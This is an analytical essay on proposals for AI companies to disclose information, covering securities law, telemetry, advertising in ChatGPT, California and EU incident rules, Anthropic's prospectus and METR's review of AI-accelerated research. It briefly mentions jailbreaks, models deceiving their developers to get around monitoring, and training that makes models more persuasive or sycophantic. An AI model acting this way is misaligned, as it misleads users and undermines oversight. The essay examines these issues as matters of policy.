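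Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, along with a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of present harms. Their figures partly support this. Medical uses and misinformation each made up about 1.5 percent of university papers but only about 0.6 and 0.5 percent, respectively, of company papers. Accuracy, which includes false answers and coding errors, made up 1.6 percent of company papers and 0.8 percent of university ones. This also fits the commercial explanation, since customers notice errors and companies gain by fixing them. But persuasion and sycophancy made up almost the same small share of papers from both groups, even though universities don't sell chatbots. Lack of access to companies' data may better explain why universities neglect these topics.

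The keyword search is crude, since it would miss a paper about "emotional dependence" and include one that mentions finance in passing. The researchers also left out system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, which do discuss persuasion. The paper's breakdown by universities and companies adds up to 8,261 papers instead of 9,439. More importantly, published papers can't show what companies study privately, and a company may know a good deal about how attached its users become without ever publishing it.

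The researchers propose giving outsiders access to telemetry, the logs and records that companies already use to monitor their systems. For high-risk uses, companies would supply privacy-protected event logs, records of how the system operated, and details of the model version and its known limits. Approved academics would get limited samples, auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. This differs from O'Reilly's 2023 plan, in which companies would choose and calculate the metrics themselves. With logs, outsiders could measure things the company had not thought to count or had preferred not to count.

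### Protocols as disclosure

By then the project was moving away from mandatory reports. O'Reilly's essay *Disclosures. I do not think that word means what you think* (2025), published in the project's newsletter, Asimov's Addendum, treats technical protocols, the rules systems use to exchange information, as a form of disclosure. When someone opens a web page, the browser sends the server information about what kind of program it is and which formats and languages it accepts, and the server replies in a standard form. Each side discloses what the other needs, so strangers can build programs that work together without asking permission.

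O'Reilly wants similar rules for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as booking a trip. An agent would have to identify itself, the person it acts for and what that person has authorized. He sees the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, as a first step. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) also argues that technology companies are hoarding users' data to try to lock them in, and that open protocols could help competition by letting that data move to rival services.

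Companies follow a protocol because their products won't work with others otherwise, and they disclose information during each transaction. A 10-K, by contrast, is written for people to read, and companies file it months after the events because the law requires it. Protocols therefore solve part of the enforcement problem, but only for information the other side needs to complete the transaction. A hotel's booking system has to verify that an agent is authorized to pay, but it doesn't need information about why the agent chose that hotel or whether the agent's developer earned a commission. Similarly, the web's protocols did not stop Google or Amazon from filling their results with ads.

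O'Reilly's reasons for the change were partly political. In March 2025 he wrote that the time to set rules for disclosing AI operating metrics was "now", but later in the same essay he wrote that it was too early to standardize them. In *Missing Mechanisms for the Agentic Economy*, a later essay from Asimov's Addendum, he writes that he had hoped to get operating metrics into AI regulation while governments were still willing to regulate, but "that window was very short". He calls the failure productive because it led the project to look for other ways to influence the market. He did not solve the original problem, though, and in the same essay he asks who decides whether ChatGPT shows a user Booking.com or Airbnb, and on what basis.

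### Advertising in AI assistants

That question became more pressing in 2026. Olson (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called ads a last resort in 2024, and that the company burned through about $8 billion in cash in 2025. In January 2026, OpenAI announced ads below ChatGPT's answers for US users of the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. Fortune reported in *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that Google had said two days earlier that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app.

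ChatGPT's ad business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published on August 31, put ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion and ChatGPT's audience at more than a billion people a week, or about a dollar a year per weekly user. In early December, chief financial officer Sarah Friar said the rate was $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holiday period, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

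Outsiders can't tell from these figures why revenue tripled. OpenAI had opened ad sales in more countries and holiday shopping raised demand, but the company could also have put ads in more conversations or charged more for each click. Mazzucato, O'Reilly and Strauss found the same gap in Alphabet's reports on search, and some of their proposed metrics would need little change to fill it.

| Platform metric | Version for an AI assistant or agent |
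|---|---|
| Monthly users | Carries over, split between free, ad-supported and paid plans, with business customers counted separately |
| Ads per page, by decile | Ads per answer and per conversation, by decile |
| Clicks on organic results and on ads | Needs replacing: how often answers recommend companies that pay, compared with answers produced without commercial influence |
| Traffic to outside sites | Visits sent to outside sites, plus the number of sites read and the number cited |
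| Sales volume and seller fees | Value of purchases made through the assistant, and commissions earned |
| Account of monetization | Carries over, with an explanation of what training rewards |

OpenAI already compiles some of this. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) notes that advertisers would receive aggregate figures on how their ads perform. But according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, OpenAI said in early 2026 that its user numbers were at record highs and did not give the numbers or split them between free and paid plans.

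Counting visits to outside sites would miss the sites an assistant reads but sends no visitors to. The AI Disclosures Project has studied this "attribution gap", the difference between the number of relevant sites an assistant uses and the number it cites. *Year One*, the project's report, describes major gaps at Gemini and Perplexity, an AI search service, while OpenAI's logs were harder to inspect.

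The comparison between organic results and ads is the hardest to replace. On Amazon, researchers could find an advertised product's place in the unpaid ranking. A chatbot usually gives one answer, with no public list of alternatives. Breunig (2025) argued in *If we use AI to make decisions for us* that ads inside the text would undermine the product because people come to ChatGPT for the best answer. OpenAI promises to label its ads, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT recommends. It could support that promise with a test that nobody outside the company can run properly. OpenAI would regularly give the same requests to ChatGPT and to a version with no access to advertising data, and publish how often the recommendations differ.

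Labels are the more common proposal. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), published on Schneier on Security, suggests that governments require companies to disclose paid endorsements. A label helps users judge a single answer if they notice it, but it cannot show whether the whole service is changing. Many Amazon customers apparently do not notice the labels there. O'Reilly compares such notices to food ingredient labels, which he considers useful but far too limited.

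Even the comparison test could miss commercial influence that entered through training. If a company rewarded its model for longer conversations or more clicks on ads, the model might become more persuasive without favoring any particular advertiser. In March 2025, O'Reilly noted that developers treat persuasiveness as a risk to reduce, but warned that with an advertising business it would probably become "a feature to be dialed up to eleven". The project's *Our Anthropic IPO Christmas Wishlist* (2025) therefore calls for disclosure of what a company optimizes for at each stage of training and which commercial incentives shape those choices. It also calls for data on usage, refusal rates, attempts to bypass safeguards and harmful outputs, as part of a wider plan to use US securities law.

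Asking an AI company what its training rewards is better than asking how many ads it shows, but the question is also easier to evade. A company can truthfully answer "helpfulness" when it means high user ratings, and Strauss and colleagues cite research in which people sometimes preferred a well-written, flattering answer to a correct one. A useful disclosure would have to name the training signals, such as ratings, return visits or purchases, and report how persuasion and sycophancy changed from one model version to the next.

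### Harms that companies do not measure

O'Reilly's 2023 essay includes a serious objection to starting from companies' own metrics. The computer scientist Peter Norvig, who reviewed a draft, distinguished the user of an AI system from the people it affects and from society at large. If a system advises on bail, the judge is the user. The system also affects the accused, past and future victims, and their families, while society bears the effects of mass incarceration. The developer might measure whether judges find the advice useful and learn nothing about its effects on other people or society. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, added that harms to society need broader and longer measurement than companies usually carry out.

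O'Reilly replied that such harms are usually hard to anticipate. He suggested that pausing assembly-line production in 1908 would not have revealed how mass production would affect the 20th century, and that mandatory transparency and institutions that can enforce accountability are therefore a better response to uncertainty. This is a fair answer to people who want to list every harm in advance, but it doesn't address Narayanan's point about who measures the harm and for how long.

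O'Reilly gave a better reply in a 2023 interview with The Rockefeller Foundation, saying that published metrics also let outsiders see what a company is not measuring. A regulator who finds no figure for misuse can ask for one, and O'Reilly thought companies could count people using AI to do bad things as easily as they count other users. Counting works for harms that pass through the company's systems. With access to logs, researchers could also look for patterns that the company had not counted.

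Neither would reach the accused person in the bail example, who may never use the system. To learn whether its advice kept people in jail unnecessarily, someone would have to combine the developer's records with court records and follow the cases for years. Public agencies and independent researchers would have to do most of that work. Companies could help by disclosing where courts use their systems, which version each court used and when it changed.

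## Using securities law to govern AI companies

In October 2025, Strauss and O'Reilly published *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* with Sruly Rosenblat and Isobel Moure, their colleagues at the AI Disclosures Project. The paper proposes overseeing AI companies through the disclosure system that the SEC already runs. Mazzucato is not an author of this paper, which cites the earlier proposal for platforms. That proposal listed figures that every large platform would have to publish. Under the 2025 plan, companies would mainly report what they themselves judge to be material.

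### The materiality test

In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), it held that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 5 percent chance of losing a lawsuit that would cost it $4 billion. The expected loss is $200 million, or 2 percent of the company's value, so investors would probably want to know about the suit even though the company is likely to win. The court has refused to set a fixed percentage as the threshold for materiality.

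US law requires companies to disclose a material fact only when a specific item on an SEC form calls for it, or when leaving it out would make another statement misleading. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that investors cannot use the SEC's main anti-fraud rule to sue a company for pure silence. A company that suffers a serious AI failure may therefore have no duty to announce it promptly, which is why the paper proposes adding a new item to an SEC form.

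### The cybersecurity precedent

Mazzucato, O'Reilly and Strauss use a 2023 SEC rule on cyberattacks as their model. SEC staff first advised companies on disclosing cyber risks in 2011, and the commission issued its own statement in 2018 before adopting the binding rule. The rule requires a company to report a material cyber incident in an 8-K, the short report on important events, within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. That decision may come weeks after the company discovers the attack. The company must also explain in its annual 10-K report how it manages cyber risk and who oversees it.

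Strauss and colleagues write that companies now report attacks faster and in more comparable form, and appear to be spending more on cybersecurity. They credit this partly to strong enforcement, which has since become less reliable. American banking groups petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to repeal the 8-K item, and in November 2025 the agency dropped its best-known cyber disclosure case, against the software company SolarWinds.

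AI incidents are also harder to identify than cyberattacks, in which somebody has broken in. If a bank's borrowers default more often than its AI model predicted, the cause may be a bad model, bad data or a recession, and the bank can choose which of these to blame.

### The five steps

The SEC would begin by publishing guidance on which AI events are likely to be material. The paper's examples include systemic model failures, major outages, errors that force a company to compensate many customers, important changes to safety guardrails, and the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on. Guidance does not bind companies, but the SEC's 2011 guidance on cyber risks gave them a template for their reports.

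A new 8-K item would then require companies to report material AI incidents promptly. A bank would not have to report that it had replaced a model, but it might have to file a report if the new model mispriced its loans. A standing section of the 10-K would cover how the company uses, tests and monitors AI, who is accountable for it, and which outside models, data sources and cloud providers the company depends on. Companies would tag the main entries in a machine-readable format so that analysts could compare them. The fourth step is enforcement, especially against "AI washing", or false claims about a company's use of AI.

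Operating metrics have a smaller role than in the platform proposal. The paper suggests that companies watch for unusual changes in measures such as daily users, time spent, harmful outputs and jailbreaks (successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards). A large change would prompt the company's lawyers to consider whether it must file an 8-K. But the company might not publish the figures, in which case outsiders could not check that decision or follow a slow trend. Georgiev's objection to materiality applies here too, since an incident that would ruin a small company may be immaterial to Alphabet.

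The last step concerns private companies, which must obey anti-fraud rules but do not file 10-Ks or 8-Ks. A company used to have to start reporting once it had 500 shareholders of record. The JOBS Act of 2012 raised the threshold to 2,000, or 500 who are not "accredited" (wealthy or high-earning), and excluded employees who receive shares as pay from the count. Strauss and colleagues want to reverse these changes. They would also require a company to register once its private fundraising under an exemption called Regulation D reaches a limit, such as $1 billion in total or 250 shareholders.

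Special purpose vehicles, which pool many people's money to buy shares and count as a single shareholder, predate the 2012 act, which Mazzucato, O'Reilly and Strauss also blame for them. Goldman Sachs planned to sell Facebook shares to its clients through such a vehicle in early 2011. Repealing the act would therefore not prevent their use, and the proposal to count the investors behind each vehicle may matter more than the repeal.

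### What companies already file

To show that existing reports fall short, the four authors collected 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. Most were about business matters, such as licensing deals, contracts for computing power and financial results. They used GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, to classify the tone of the 7,440 filings from which they could extract enough text. It labeled 66.6 percent positive, 18.4 percent negative and 15.1 percent neutral.

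This shows that companies mostly use 8-Ks to share good news about AI, but not that they concealed incidents. Companies use 8-Ks to announce contracts, so many of the filings will be positive, and the paper gives no comparison with 8-Ks on other subjects. A company with no serious AI failures would produce the same pattern as one that hid them. A better test would start from known incidents at public companies and check how many led to a filing. Researchers could run the same test on cyberattacks before and after 2023, which would also show how much the cyber rule changed disclosure.

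Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together made 56 of the filings, less than 1 percent. Few events are large enough to be material at these companies, so the authors conclude that a 10-K requirement would do more than an 8-K item to make the companies disclose.

Their other evidence is mixed. The software company Arize AI found that 56 percent of Fortune 500 companies listed AI as a risk in their latest annual reports in 2024, but an academic study that the paper cites found such passages superficial. The paper also reports 7 class actions over misleading AI claims in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in part of 2025. Three small counts, one of them incomplete, are not enough to show that these lawsuits are rising almost exponentially, as the paper claims.

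### Material effects or dangerous capabilities

Many AI safety rules apply once a model passes a technical threshold, such as the amount of computation used in training or the ability to help someone make a weapon. Strauss and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and would start from an AI system's effects on a company's operations, customers and earnings. Courts and investors already know how to argue about such effects. In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) add that the risks companies should disclose come from market competition, "not rogue models".

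However, investors may not care about harm to other people. The paper cites a lawsuit against Character.AI, a chatbot company, and Google over a teenager's suicide, which a chatbot allegedly encouraged. A court let the case proceed in May 2025, almost 15 months after the boy died. Even then, a single claim like this was far too small to matter to an investor in Alphabet, Google's parent company. If a chatbot makes people lonelier and keeps them subscribed, investors gain from the harm until lawsuits or new laws make it expensive.

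Very large harms raise a different problem, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June. Suppose it faced a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cause $10 trillion in damage. The expected loss would be $100 billion for society but at most $9.65 billion for shareholders. The shareholders' loss would still be material, so the test can lead a company to report a catastrophic risk. But investors would count less than a tenth of the damage, and their maximum expected loss would be the same if the accident were ten times worse.

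An 8-K filed after an incident also comes too late to prevent it. Mazzucato, O'Reilly and Strauss reply partly that the yearly section on controls, and 8-Ks on weakened guardrails, could warn people before anyone is hurt. They concede that no disclosure system can fix every AI risk, and that corporate reports cannot fully deal with opaque models or behavior that emerges unexpectedly. Their reply is reasonable for faulty products but weak for catastrophes, because the SEC checks whether a company has described its risks and has no power to stop it from taking them.

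### California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI come closer to addressing catastrophes. The code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act.

| | SEC plan | California law | EU code, safety chapter |
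|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Public companies, and large private ones if the law changes | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Signatories with models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Before an incident | Yearly account of AI risks and controls | Public safety framework, and a public report with each new model | Safety framework and model reports, sent to the EU's AI Office |
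| What counts as an incident | A material effect on the business | Mainly deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, but also some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, security, rights or property |
| Deadline | Four business days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who receives incident reports | Everyone | State emergency officials | The AI Office and, in some cases, national authorities |

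California's rule on deception is the clearest difference. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, the developer must tell the state even if nobody was harmed and no customer noticed. Mazzucato, O'Reilly and Strauss's criticism of technical thresholds applies only partly to these laws. The laws mostly use computing power to determine which developers must report, and a regulator can know how much a model used before it has hurt anyone. What those developers must report depends on harm or dangerous behavior.

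Securities law has its own advantages, since its reports are public and the penalties can be much larger. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Under securities law, investors who sue over a false statement can claim the money they lost. Strauss and colleagues see the EU's rules as a complement to their plan and suggest that companies reuse the logs and incident records they already keep for European regulators.

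### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's decision to sell shares tested the plan a year later. The company announced on June 1, 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC, and it published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. An S-1 contains the prospectus that investors read before a company first sells shares to the public. Once the SEC declares the S-1 effective, buyers can sue the company over a material error or omission in it without proving intent to deceive.

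Anthropic filed its S-1 although Congress had not changed the JOBS Act. By then the company had raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz's close reading of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Mazzucato, O'Reilly and Strauss suggest limiting private fundraising to $1 billion, so their rule would probably have forced Anthropic to disclose its finances years earlier.

Anthropic's financial disclosures are detailed. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that third-quarter revenue reached $17.0 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic attributed its operating loss for the quarter mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2 billion of charges for matching donations. Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business news site, adds that computing costs fell from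 160 percent of revenue in 2025 to 48 percent in the first half of 2026. Competitors could not learn anything comparable about Amazon's cloud business in its first nine years.

Anthropic also describes its dependence on a few suppliers, as the authors' 10-K section would require. Its commitments, almost all for computing and infrastructure, total about $895 billion, including $121 billion to Google's cloud business. Huxiu lists further agreements worth $110 billion with Amazon and about $45 billion with Microsoft. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell their own AI models or assistants, so Anthropic relies on its competitors for much of its capacity.

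Anthropic discloses much less about usage. It counts more than 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year, and about 250 who brought in more than $10 million. It also reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. About 83 percent of revenue in 2025 came from usage-based charges. These figures all measure money and don't show how many people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, what they use it for or how often it refuses a request, information the AI Disclosures Project had asked to see before the company went public.

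The prospectus's safety disclosures go well beyond the boilerplate that the academic study found in annual reports. Huxiu counts six risk factors about AI itself, including risks from weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, notes a warning that human reviewers may not keep pace with AI agents, and Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, quotes another that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. But Mowshowitz finds that the prospectus mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly, treats the problem of controlling AI mostly as an ordinary engineering matter, and plays down the danger.

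Mowshowitz also says Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, or "closing the loop", and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. That supports Strauss and O'Reilly's view that competition drives AI risk. But it undermines their contrast between market risks and rogue models, because competition is pushing Anthropic toward the kind of system that most worries people who fear rogue models.

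Investors have little direct power to object. The founders' company will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic will choose most of the board. Shareholders who dislike what Anthropic discloses can sell or sue. Selling could still have some effect, because Anthropic's commitments are almost seven times its $131 billion in cash and it may need to raise more money.

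### The amendment on AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The company reaches this threshold if it observes, or expects to observe, two years of progress at the earlier pace within one year. Automated research must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Zinner (2026) compared what the company told investors about this threshold in three versions of the prospectus in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

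On October 26, Anthropic said it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it happened. On November 2, it said it had already failed to notice one in time and "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for its newest model, dated November 9, Anthropic said it did not think that model met the threshold. Both statements can be true, since the system card covers a single model and the November 10 statement concerns the company's future research.

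Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The public apparently learned of an important safety finding from a document written for investors, under ordinary rules that have no AI section. This is the best evidence so far for Strauss and colleagues' plan, but it fits their theory poorly because Anthropic disclosed that it had passed a technical threshold, before any incident and largely on the basis of a forecast.

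Fear of lawsuits may not have been the only cause. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published two reports on the same question on November 5, between the two amendments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold by then.

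### The evidence that METR could not publish

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's main measure, Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

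Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, details of what was holding research back, and forecasts for future models. The forecasts matter most for the prospectus because Anthropic based its finding partly on what it expected. According to Zinner, Anthropic did not identify the future models in the November 10 amendment or say how much acceleration it expected, or when.

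Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This protects its business, but there is also a real safety reason for it, because publishing a faster way to build AI could make the race more dangerous. Such secrecy can also keep relevant information from the public, as an earlier case shows. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public wording was accurate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

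Financial auditors don't publish their evidence either, but the public relies on their opinions because the law requires audits, sets standards for them and punishes auditors who ignore those standards. METR had much less protection. Anthropic alone decided what to redact, and midway through the work it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR took no payment but acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions. A legal duty to admit qualified evaluators, with limits on what a company can withhold from their reports, would address these problems better than another section in the 10-K.

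### OpenAI and the SEC

OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare with Anthropic's. In late October, Huxiu described Anthropic as the first of the competing American AI companies to file publicly. OpenAI could submit a draft confidentially, as Anthropic did, and the public would not see it for months.

The SEC has moved further toward less frequent reporting than toward AI disclosure. Its proposal to let companies report results twice a year was still under debate in late November 2026. Strauss and colleagues had been willing to accept less frequent reports in exchange for stronger 8-Ks and 10-Ks. They disclose in their paper that O'Reilly is an investor in the Long Term Stock Exchange, which had campaigned for the change. Stronger filings look unlikely under the SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins. When the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended AI disclosure guidance in December 2025,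 Atkins argued against writing special requirements for each new technology and said the existing rules could cover AI.

Half-yearly reports could hide large swings between quarters. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, but its quarterly figures show that it lost about $1.7 billion in the first three months and made $974 million in the next three. An 8-K item for AI incidents would not replace that information, because quarterly profits and losses are not incidents.
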